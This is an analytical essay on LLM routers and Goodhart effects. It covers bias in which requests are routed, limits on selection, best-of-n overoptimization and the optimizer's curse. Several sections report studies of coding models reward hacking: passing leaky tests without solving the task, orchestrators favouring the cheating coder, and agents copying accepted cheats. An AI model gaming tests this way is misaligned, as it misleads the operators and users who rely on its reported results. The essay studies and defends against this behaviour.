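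The RouteLLM routers sent nearly all the easy maths and code to GPT-4o, including "Calculate 15 - 62?". Kassem and colleagues added maths or coding keywords to writing, science and role-play requests that had been going to the weak model, and on average 98% of them switched to the strong one. Raising the threshold from around 0.6 to around 0.8 cut the share of MT-Bench maths questions sent to GPT-4o from 100% to 0%, as one would expect if the router gave every maths question a similar score.

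This is good evidence that the RouteLLM routers relied on a question's subject. However, Kassem and colleagues give no accuracy figures to support their claim that the weak models answer the simple questions as well as GPT-4o. The commercial routers also fit their conclusion poorly. The one for Anthropic's models sent only 7% of the easy LeetCode problems to the stronger model, but 64% of the simple arithmetic.

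The results for harmful requests are more worrying. The matrix factorization router sent 96% of them to Mistral-7B, which complied with every one, whereas GPT-4o refused them all when they came without an added attack. The cause may be Arena voters who wanted harmful answers and voted for a weak model that complied over a strong one that refused, producing training labels that favour the weak model for similar requests. Kassem and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that 45 of 48 harmful requests sent to the weak model closely resembled examples in the training data. For maths and code, they suggested in a 2025 preprint that most of the labels favoured the strong model, but they didn't confirm this, which would have required sorting about 100,000 examples by subject.

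More recent tests had similar results. Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers in 14 settings and found that the correlation between a question's difficulty and the chosen model's ability, on a scale from −1 to 1, never exceeded 0.20. Among questions from the same source, it was indistinguishable from zero for most of the routers. *RouterArena* (2025) concludes that routers fall short mainly because they are bad at recognising when a cheaper model is good enough.

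Ignoring difficulty isn't always a mistake, however. Wang and colleagues write the gain from using the strong model as

σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the strong and weak models' abilities, d is the question's difficulty and σ is a curve that converts the difference into a probability of success. With abilities of 2 and 0, a question of difficulty 1 gives the strong model a 73% chance and the weak one 27%, so the gain is 46 points. At difficulty 5 both will almost certainly fail, and the gain is only 4 points. A router that sends the hardest questions to the cheap model may be following its objective correctly. Whether that is good for users depends on whether the strong model's failed attempts are more useful to them than the weak model's. Sending one-step arithmetic to GPT-4o has no such excuse, because the gain is near zero there too and the cost is much higher.

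### Which Goodhart effects a one-shot router can produce

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides Goodhart effects into four kinds. Under this classification, selecting among existing options can produce regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects require someone to intervene in the system, and adversarial effects require other agents with their own goals.

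The regressional effect arises because a score reflects both quality and error, so choosing the highest score also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Every router that compares imperfect predictions has this problem. Suppose two models each have a 70% chance of success on a request, and each prediction is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. Three times out of four, at least one prediction is 80%. The chosen model's average prediction is therefore 75%, but it succeeds only 70% of the time. Users are no worse off here because the models are equally good, though the operator will overestimate the success rate. When one model is better, the same errors will sometimes make the router choose the worse one.

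The size of the loss depends on the kind of error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors follow a normal distribution. But if huge errors are common enough compared with exceptional quality, quality can fall as the score rises among the top-scoring options. A one-shot router is partly protected from this because a predicted probability can't exceed 1 and a small pool contains few options to overrate.

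An extremal effect occurs when selection leads to unusual cases where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. A one-shot router only chooses among models, ideally ones whose ordinary answers the operator has already examined, so it can't write an extreme answer itself. But it can still go wrong on unfamiliar requests, such as the Polish contract described earlier. A very long catalogue makes this more likely, because it may include an odd model that does well on the labels for reasons that don't carry over to real use.

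Causal effects are harder to attribute to a router. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) discusses answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer. If so, selecting for length gives users longer answers that are no better. A router could do this by favouring a wordy model, but Manheim and Garrabrant would class the result as a regressional or extremal effect, because the router only selects among models.

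An operator can change how users behave by changing the product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoted the GPT-5 router as a way to deal with a confusing list of models, according to Fortune (2025). If an operator treats switching between models as a sign of dissatisfaction and then hides that list, users will switch less even if they are no happier. A router with fixed parameters can't do this itself, but one that keeps learning from its users may be able to change their behaviour.

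A one-shot router doesn't produce adversarial effects by itself either, but users and model suppliers can exploit it. Users who learn that coding words get them the expensive model can add such words to every request. A supplier paid per request has a reason to tune its model to score well on the router's labels, including by cheating on the tests used to produce them.

### Whether the coordination point is special

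Any component trained on a flawed proxy can have these faults. The case for extra scrutiny of routers is based on their position, and partly on their reach, since every request passes through them.

The harm can also fall mostly on one group while barely changing the average. Suppose 3% of a service's users write in Polish, and the router wrongly classifies their requests as easy. Their success rate drops from 90% to 60%, but the overall rate falls by only 0.9 percentage points, which an operator could easily attribute to chance or accept in exchange for a large saving.

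Testing each model separately can miss a router's faults. Suppose Model A gets 100% of medical questions and 60% of legal ones right, and Model B does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both models score 80%, but a router that sends the medical questions to Model B and the legal ones to Model A scores 60%. In a simpler case, from an engineer's anecdote in tianpan.co's *The Router Is the Product* (2026), a team's main model kept passing its weekly tests while the router sent 71% of queries to a cheap model that had no tests. Nobody has verified the story, but the mistake would be easy to make.

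Sceptics reply that the same is true of any fixed default model. If a company sends every request to one model, that model's faults reach everyone. The model may be bad at Polish, and an average score will hide this too. The company probably chose it from a leaderboard, which is also a proxy. A router might even limit the damage, since a fault in one model then affects only the requests sent to it.

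This reply largely defeats the argument from reach and most of the argument about groups, but it is weaker against the argument about testing. A company can find a default model's weakness in Polish by testing that model in Polish. In the medical and legal example, the fault is in how the router matches questions to models, so testing either model alone would not reveal it. A router also applies its proxy to every request, whereas a company choosing a default applies it once. If a judge overrates confident medical prose, a router can learn to use the most confident model for the questions where the judge is wrong.

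The testing problem is fairly easy to fix, however. The operator can run the same test questions through the router and score the answers that users would receive, broken down by language and subject. The test needs a better measure of quality than the one used to train the router, or it will repeat that measure's mistakes.

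## Testing whether routing favours models that cheat on the measure

Testing the whole system helps only if the models in the pool can't cheat on the test. Many coding models learn by trial and error against automatic tests, and some learn to pass a test without doing the work it is meant to check, which researchers call reward hacking. A router trained on the results would treat these false passes as successes and might send the cheating model more work.

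Models differ in how often they cheat, so a router's choice among them can affect how much cheating occurs. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Copied answers can also make pass records misleading. Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max to solve coding problems. In 57% of them, Opus had found the published fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. A router trained on pass records from such attempts would learn little about how well Opus handles bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

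### Giving an orchestrator a cheating coder

Hu and colleagues tested directly whether a router sends more work to a model that cheats. They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, to cheat at coding. They trained each one on about 47,000 invented documents that described ways to fool the test software, then on ordinary instructions, and finally rewarded it for passing tests on hard programming problems. The tests were leaky, meaning that a model could make the software report a pass for a program that didn't work. They counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the leaky test and failed a stricter one. They confirmed all 400 of the cheats they checked by hand.

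In the routing experiment, an orchestrator assigned each problem to one of four coders. One was a cheating coder and the others were Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Hu and colleagues call it an orchestrator, but it only picked a coder, which is a router's job. For each coder, it saw a code name, a size, a relative cost, the pass rate on the leaky test and some or all of the earlier submissions. The sizes and costs were made up. The cheating coder cost 2 per problem, and the others cost 1, 4 and 8. The orchestrator was told to get as many problems as possible solved correctly while keeping costs down. It learned only how well its chosen coder did, as in a contextual bandit.

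A coder that costs 2 might get work just because it is cheap. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment but replaced the cheating coder with a clean version of the same model, under the same code name, size and cost. Several orchestrators had picked the cheating coder more often than the clean one. The researchers then removed the sizes and costs and asked the orchestrators only for as many correct solutions as possible. Each coder got one problem at the start, and those four rounds didn't count. Several orchestrators still picked the cheating coder "substantially more often" than the clean one, so its low price can't be the whole explanation.

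This is good evidence that a coordinator can send more work to a cheating model without cheating itself. The orchestrators wrote no code, and their instructions called for correct solutions. Several favoured the coder that had cheated, even though they could read its cheating submissions.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about learned routers. The orchestrators were language models following written instructions, and only some of them showed the effect. Hu and colleagues give no average across all of them, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur but not how often to expect it. The cheating coders were also unusual, since models that had the reward training without the invented documents rarely passed even the leaky tests. On the other hand, many learned routers train only on past scores and never see the answers that earned them, so they would be less likely than these orchestrators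 to notice cheating.

### How better learning can lower true success

An invented example shows what could happen with a router that learns from a leaky test. Coder A cheats. It passes 95% of the tests but solves only 2% of the tasks. Coder B is honest, passing 60% and solving 55%. The router is a bandit that tries both and then shifts work to the one with the better pass record. If it sends a share s of the tasks to Coder A, the results are:

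recorded pass rate = 0.60 + 0.35s

true success rate = 0.55 − 0.53s

The table compares four routers over 1,000 tasks. For each percentage point the pass rate rises, the true success rate falls by about 1.5 points.

| Router | Tests passed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks Coder B | 600 | 550 |
| Picks at random | 775 | 285 |
| Slow learner: splits 400 tasks evenly, then always picks Coder A | 880 | 126 |
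| Fast learner: splits 40 tasks evenly, then always picks Coder A | 943 | 31 |

The fast learner scores highest of the four on the measure it was given but gives users the worst results. If Coder A is also cheaper, changing the cost weight λ can't fix this, because Coder A does better on both parts of the score.

The operator would see the pass rate keep improving. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found a similar divergence when a model was trained against an automatic checker that made mistakes. When half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, the acceptance rate rose while the share of correct answers fell. When only a tenth were wrong at the start, both rose. Someone looking only at the checker's record couldn't tell the two cases apart.

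Selecting on a score doesn't always favour cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a process that repeatedly rewrote AI agents and selected among them by a numeric grade. When researchers tested the agents on a different kind of task, the later ones cheated less than the earlier ones, though the tests didn't show which rewrites were responsible. In the invented example, the harm depends on Coder A scoring higher than Coder B. If Coder B passed 97% of the tests, the same bandit would learn to use Coder B.

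Cheating is most likely to beat honest work on hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks in the example are easy and half are hard. Coder B passes the tests on 98% of the easy tasks and solves 96% of them, and it passes on 22% of the hard tasks and solves 14%, so its averages are unchanged. Coder A does equally well on both kinds. A router that could tell easy tasks from hard ones would send the easy ones to Coder B and the hard ones to Coder A. It would pass the tests on 96.5% of tasks and solve 49%. That solve rate is much better than the fast learner's but worse than always using Coder B. Nearly all the remaining harm would fall on people with hard tasks, whose success rate would drop from 14% to 2%.

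Another experiment by Hu and colleagues fits this pattern. A clean model read solutions from a cheating coder and three honest ones, saw which had passed the leaky test, and wrote a final answer. When the cheating coder and at least one honest coder had passed, fewer than 1% of the final answers were cheats, whichever model wrote them. When only the cheating coder had passed, the rate reached 43% for Claude Opus 4.7, but several other models never submitted a cheat.

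### Whether accepted cheating spreads

A router that favours a cheating model could also affect the other models in its pool, if the models can read one another's work. This could be a concern for coding agents, which often share files and records, but not for a service in which each model answers alone.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. Agents had instructions not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, which the system had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that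 saw only honest work.

Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test, and rejection only partly deterred them from cheating. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

It is less clear whether the habit lasts. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared when the conversation wasn't carried over. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see six neighbours' code, with no acceptance labels. In these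 networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

These rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary work, because honest agents had no way to pass, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and 14 of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Hu and colleagues found almost the reverse with older models. After reading ten passing submissions from a cheating coder, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its own submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. An operator therefore can't judge a model by its supplier and would have to test the versions in the pool.

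Cheating can also spread without anyone introducing it deliberately. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes AI agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent discovered how to make the checking software accept statements the agent hadn't proved. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for techniques found the fake proofs.

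Hu and colleagues worked out when a small amount of cheating will grow. In their model, each agent reads k passing submissions from the agent before it. The growth factor is

R = k·θ₁/u₀

where θ₁ is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among the k submissions, and u₀ is the chance that it passes after seeing none. If R is above 1, a small share of cheats grows from one agent to the next, and if R is below 1 it shrinks. For example, take an agent that reads five submissions and has a 10% chance of copying a single cheat. If it can pass 80% of the problems honestly, R is 0.625. If it can pass only 40%, R is 1.25, because there are fewer honest submissions to dilute the cheats.

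Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when the cheating code came with comments justifying it. Without the comments, R was below 1. They point out that an orchestrator that favours a cheating coder would expose the others to more of its code, but they didn't measure how much extra cheating this would cause.

### Remedies and their cost in honest work

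Hu and colleagues tested two remedies on a team in which a cheating model wrote the plans and a clean model wrote the code. In one, the coder had to check whether its program really solved the problem and rewrite it if not. This reduced cheating for every coder they tested, but most still cheated sometimes.

The other remedy was a verifier, a separate model that reads each submission and accepts or rejects it. Verifiers blocked most cheats. When the coder and planner could revise their work after a rejection, several verifiers let through no cheats or almost none. Most verifiers did worse when told that the submission had passed the leaky test, so an operator should probably withhold that result from them.

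Hu and colleagues found that even the verifiers that let almost no cheats through rejected some correct programs. A team that can revise and resubmit may lose only time from a false rejection, but a service that gets one attempt might have nothing to deliver.

A verifier that rejects honest work can also be less effective at stopping cheating from spreading. In Hu and colleagues' analysis, checking submissions before other agents see them multiplies R by a/b, where a is the share of cheats the verifier accepts and b is the share of other passing submissions it accepts. If R starts at 3.4, a verifier that accepts 10% of cheats and 80% of other passing submissions reduces it to about 0.43, and the cheating dies out. If the verifier accepts 10% of cheats but only 30% of other passing submissions, R is about 1.13, and the cheating can still grow.

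Catching a cheat before the system accepts it also helps. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat about the faulty test. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no acceptance labels, but 82% did if it already marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

None of these experiments tested whether a verifier changes which coder gets the work. That would depend on which results the operator records for the router to learn from. Suppose a verifier in the invented example rejects 98% of Coder A's passing submissions and 10% of Coder B's. If the router learns from the verifier's decisions, Coder A's success rate falls from 95% to about 2% and Coder B's from 60% to 54%, so the router switches to Coder B. If the verifier only blocks delivery and the router still learns from the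 leaky test, the router will keep sending tasks to Coder A, and the verifier will reject almost all of Coder A's work.

Removing bad models from the pool has a similar weakness. *Among Us* (2026) proposes an outside supervisor that scores the models' initial outputs and disables the lowest-scoring models. Moslem and Kelleher report that screening by an outside supervisor recovered most of the performance lost to suspicious models. But if the supervisor scored outputs with the leaky test, it would disable Coder B before Coder A.

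An operator may be able to find a model like Coder A by checking only a sample of its results. Garg and Sagtani recommend comparing a judge's scores with exact answers before using the scores to train a router, and for code, an operator could similarly check passing submissions with a stricter test. In a random sample of 20 passing submissions from each coder, about 18 of Coder B's would be real solutions, compared with probably one or none of Coder A's.

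## Calculating the most a router can select for

A router can only favour a cheating coder that is on the operator's list. Sceptics argue that a short list allows little harm, and for a one-shot router a few lines of arithmetic are enough to calculate the maximum.

### One choice among K models

A choice between two options can carry one bit of information, and each doubling of the options adds another. A choice among K models therefore carries at most log₂ K bits, which is 1.6 bits for three models and 8.6 bits for 400. It carries less if most requests go to the same model. One word from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry 16.6 bits, so a model that writes a single word can make a finer choice than a router with 400 models.

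An operator is more likely to ask how much more common the router could make some particular bad answer. Let P_m(y|x) be the probability that model m gives answer y to request x. A router that passes x on unchanged picks each model with some probability r(m|x), so the user gets answer y with probability

P_router(y|x) = sum over the K models of r(m|x)·P_m(y|x)

This is a weighted average of the models' probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The largest can't exceed the sum of all K, because probabilities are never negative, and the sum is K times the average. Therefore

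P_router(y|x) ≤ largest P_m(y|x) ≤ K·(average of the pool's P_m(y|x))

The average on the right is how likely an answer would be if the router picked a model uniformly at random. A one-shot router can therefore make any answer at most K times as likely as random routing does. The same limit applies to any class of answers, such as all those that contain a wrong drug dose.

Suppose three models give a wrong dose in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.6% of their answers to some question. Random routing gives a wrong dose 0.3% of the time. The factor-of-three limit is therefore 0.9%, but the router can raise the rate only to 0.6%, by always choosing the third model. It could reach the limit only if one model gave all the wrong doses.

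The factor also depends on what the operator compares the router with. Suppose an operator used to send 99% of requests to Model A and 1% to Model B. A router that moves everything to Model B can make B's characteristic mistakes 100 times as common as before, even though K is only 2. In general, the factor is 1 divided by the smallest share that any model had under the old arrangement.

The tighter limit, the largest P_m(y|x), holds only if the router chooses a model before receiving any answers. In *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, Chen (2026) proves this limit for correct answers and gives the example of ten models that each have a 10% chance of getting a question right. A one-shot router has a 10% chance of success whichever model it picks. If the models succeed independently, a system that ran all ten and could recognise a right answer would have a 65% chance.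 A system that ran all ten and selected harmful answers could raise the rate of harm by just as much. Even that system stays within the factor of K, because the chance that at least one model gives a particular answer is at most the sum of their individual chances.

An oracle router has the same advantage of hindsight, so a one-shot router cannot match its full lead, however good its predictions. For 11 open models, Chen puts the unattainable part of that lead at 0.4 percentage points on grade-school maths, 3.5 on competition maths and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions, if the models' random errors are independent.

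### The similar limit for quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit of this kind as a safety measure. Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in its place. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Picking at random makes the quantilizer less likely to choose an extreme action whose high score results from something the utility function left out.

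Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the key property as

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

where D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. If q is 1/K and D is the pool's average, this is the router's limit. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has an expected cost of at most 10 times that of its base distribution. A one-shot router with ten models has the same guarantee relative to random routing. If random routing over five models does an average of two cents' worth of damage per request, no one-shot router over those models can average more than ten cents.

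Both guarantees depend on the starting point. A quantilizer that starts from reckless actions may be reckless, and a guarantee stated as a multiple of the pool's average is not reassuring if the pool already handles some kind of request badly. Carey also found that the guarantee is useful only when the proxy errs by overrating actions. If the proxy can underrate them, either copying the base distribution or maximizing the proxy has the better guarantee. In Carey's tests on three simple games, quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximize the proxy, but somewhat worse than plain imitation in two of the games. Random routing is the router's equivalent of plain imitation and is easy to test.

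### Two models that fail on different requests

Suppose Model A fails on 0.1% of requests and Model B on 0.5%, and they never fail on the same ones. Both models succeed on 99.4% of requests, and the router's choice determines whether each of the other 0.6% succeeds. The table converts the rates into daily failures for a service with ten million requests a day.

| Routing | Failure rate | Failures per day |
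|---|---|---|
| Best possible router | 0% | 0 |
| Always Model A | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Uniform random | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| Always Model B | 0.5% | 50,000 |
| Worst possible router | 0.6% | 60,000 |

The worst router fails twice as often as random routing, which is the limit for K = 2. It adds 50,000 failures a day compared with always using Model A, but making Model B the default would add 40,000 without any router. Most of the possible damage therefore comes from having Model B in the product, which supports the sceptics.

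A router with no information about which requests cause failures will produce between 10,000 and 50,000 failures a day, depending on how it splits the traffic. If it sends a random 90% of requests to Model B because B is cheaper, there will be 46,000. The router needs information about the requests to get outside that range in either direction, so a failure rate clearly above the worst model's is strong evidence that it is systematically matching requests to the wrong model.

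The range narrows if the models' failures overlap. If Model A failed only on requests that Model B also failed on, no router could do better than 0.1% or worse than 0.5%. An operator can't calculate the overlap from the two failure rates, and has to run both models on the same requests to measure it. The range is also 0.1% to 0.5% if each model is equally likely to fail on every request, because then a router can't predict which requests will fail.

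### The gain from picking the highest prediction

So far the router could be as good or as bad as its options permit. A real router picks the highest prediction, and predictions contain errors. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives formulas for what happens when a chooser takes the best-scoring of K options whose true values and errors are independent and normally distributed:

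average true gain = h²·σ·κ

average overestimate = (1 − h²)·σ·κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects true value instead of error. κ is the average of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.49 for nine and 3.24 for 1,000.

If true value and error each have a variance of 1, the scores have a variance of 2, so σ is √2 and h² is ½. With two options, the gain is ½ × 1.41 × 0.56, or about 0.40. The table gives results in standard deviations of true value, including a case where error has four times the variance of true value.

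| K | True gain, equal variances | Overestimate, equal variances | True gain, errors with 4× the variance | Overestimate, errors with 4× the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 1.51 |
| 9 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 2.66 |
| 400 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 1.33 | 5.31 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

Suppose the quality of the models' answers to a request has a standard deviation of 5 marks out of 100, and the router's errors in predicting that quality have the same standard deviation. If the router chooses among nine models, it gains about 5 marks over a random choice but predicts a gain of about 10. Increasing the number of models from nine to 1,000 only slightly more than doubles the true gain.

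Under these assumptions, more selection never makes the result worse. The operator gets less improvement than expected, but users still benefit. The regressional Goodhart effect alone therefore can't explain cases where selecting harder leaves users worse off. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* makes the same point about reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. The paper found true scores that rose and then fell, so some other effect, or errors of a different shape, must have been responsible.

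The overestimate is known as the optimizer's curse. The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, and *Optimizer's curse*, an introductory page, quotes the paper's simplest example. When three options all have a true value of zero, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* after finding an error in their original figures. A pool with one clearly superior model should therefore produce a smaller overestimate than a pool of near-equals.

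The curse also affects the records that operators use to judge routers. Suppose 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and the operator runs each one ten times. The best record will average about 79%, although no choice of model can do better than 50%. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimate that this error grows roughly as

σ·√(2·log K / G)

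where σ is now the standard deviation of a single result, G is the number of runs per model and log is the natural logarithm. Quadrupling the runs therefore roughly halves the error. In their data on 21 models and 16 benchmarks, it inflated the oracle router's accuracy by up to 8.7%.

The winner's curse is stronger when an operator adds a new model to the pool only if it beats the current one in a test. Suppose the new model is actually worse by one standard deviation of the test's error. It will still pass about 16% of the time, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that in those cases the test overrates it by an average of 1.53 standard deviations.

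The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average, and further when there is less evidence. Suppose Model A got 9 of 10 similar requests right and Model B got 850 of 1,000. If the pool's average is 70% and the operator adds 20 results at that average to each model's record, Model A's estimate falls from 90% to 77% while Model B's stays at about 85%, so the router picks Model B instead. If every model had the same number of results, all the estimates would move towards the average by the same proportion. This would improve the router's forecast but would not change its choice when cost plays no part.

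### Best-of-n sampling and overoptimization

Much of the evidence on how selection goes wrong comes from best-of-n sampling. A system draws n answers from one model, scores them with a reward model and gives the user the highest-scoring one. Researchers measure how far this moves the output from the model's ordinary output using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes each answer, averaged over the selected answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

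To calculate it, give every possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its score, so that a single draw is equally likely to have any rank. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so an answer with rank u becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. At the very top this is n, the same factor as a router's K. Averaging the logarithm over the selected answers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n nats

which is 0.19 nats for two draws, 1.31 for nine and 5.91 for 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this widely used formula is only an upper limit. If a model has just two equally likely answers, for instance, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws the system makes.

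The formula does not limit routers, because it assumes that all n candidates come from the same source. If each of the K models in a pool gives answers that no other model gives, a router that always picks the same model shifts the output distribution by the full log K from random routing. For three models that is 1.10 nats, compared with 0.43 for best-of-3.

The example from the first section, with three possible answers and a flawed reward, shows why this difference matters. The rare third answer has the highest reward (0.64) but the lowest quality (0.4), and the model gives it 2% of the time. Best-of-n sampling has these results:

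| n | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.587 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Quality improves up to n = 4, because the third answer is still rare and the reward ranks the other two correctly. After that, the third answer appears more and more often. A small n protects users because it makes a 2% answer at most n times as likely.

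A small K gives a router no such protection if one of the models is bad. If a pool has three models, and each always gives a different one of these answers, a router that picks the highest reward gives every user the third answer, with a quality of 0.4. The bad answer is now a third of the pool instead of one draw in fifty. An operator who wants to limit the harm from a flawed proxy should therefore focus more on whether to keep the worst model in the pool than on the number of models.

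Experiments show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts to serve as proxies. For best-of-n sampling, the true score followed

R = d·(α − β·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. The experiments went up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. A three-model router's 1.10 nats would put it near the start of the curve, where selection usually helps. But the paper warns against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimization, because a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

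Theorists have since worked out when the decline is unavoidable. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under best-of-n sampling the true score either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once. In the table above, it reverses at n = 4. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a threshold, and designed a more cautious method that doesn't. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead judged answers by how often they win comparisons. They found that best-of-n was still open to reward hacking, but proved that a simple variant removes the problem. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the rise and fall on grade-school maths problems and avoided it by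 making the selection more cautious.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot propose up to 75 actions at a time and a verifier score them for safety and progress. They deliberately gave the verifier errors, such as misjudging where objects were. In one test, the verifier could choose only actions it predicted to be safe. It still chose 95 unsafe actions when picking from 5 candidates and 161 when picking from 75. No rule based on the verifier's own predictions could have caught these, because the verifier had rated them all safe.

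Selection still helped on average. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier. The damage was concentrated in particular tasks. When the robot had to hand over a soda, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75, though each figure comes from only ten attempts. Khattar and colleagues also tried choosing randomly among the high-scoring actions, favoring higher scores. This raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% under one kind of error, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% under another.

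### Steps that depend on one another

The factor of K applies to a single routing choice. It stays the same across ten million separate requests, because each user's risk, and therefore the expected total, is at most K times what it would be under random routing. The factor grows when one choice affects the next, as in a coding session where each model continues the previous model's work.

With K models in the pool, the router can make a result at each step up to K times as likely as random routing does. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so over T steps the factor can reach K^T. With three models and 50 steps, 3⁵⁰ is about 7 × 10²³, or 79 bits. A limit this large gives no protection, because it allows almost any sequence the pool could produce.

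Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps in a row, and at each step one of three models has a 90% chance of taking the required step while the other two have no chance. Random routing picks that model a third of the time, so each step has a 30% chance and all ten together have a chance of about 6 in a million. A router that picked that model every time would raise the chance of disaster to 35%. The disaster would then be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as likely, even though each choice made its own step only three times as likely.

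Best-of-n sampling compounds in the same way. Beirami and colleagues showed that when a system applies best-of-n to each successive part of an answer, the upper bound on the KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of parts. Fifty rounds of best-of-3 could reach 21.6 nats, about as much as a single round with 6.5 billion draws. Quantilizers have a related weakness. MIRI reports that Taylor showed they behave poorly in repeated games.

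A large K^T doesn't mean that a router will find the fatal sequence. The router would have to learn which early choices lead to it, and a myopic router isn't rewarded for how its choices affect later steps. It might still follow such a sequence by accident if its proxy favours the wrong model at every step. Checking the steps separately may not reveal this, since *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) found that the best model for one role in a multi-step system depends on which models fill the other roles.

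An operator can shrink the factor by restricting when the router may switch. If the router picks one model at the start of a session and keeps it, the factor is 3 again, relative to picking a model for the session at random. If it may switch at most once in 50 steps, there are 3 sequences without a switch and 49 × 3 × 2 = 294 with one. The factor is then at most 297 relative to a random choice among those sequences, or a little over 8 bits instead of 79. However, the router can't return to the large model if a session becomes difficult again.

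### Routers that rewrite the prompt

The proof of the K-fold limit assumed that every model receives the user's request unchanged. Some systems also choose a set of instructions, a length limit or how long the model should reason. The same proof works if the operator wrote these choices in advance, because they can be counted. For example, three models with 20 prepared sets of instructions make 60 options, so K = 60 and the comparison is a random choice among the 60.

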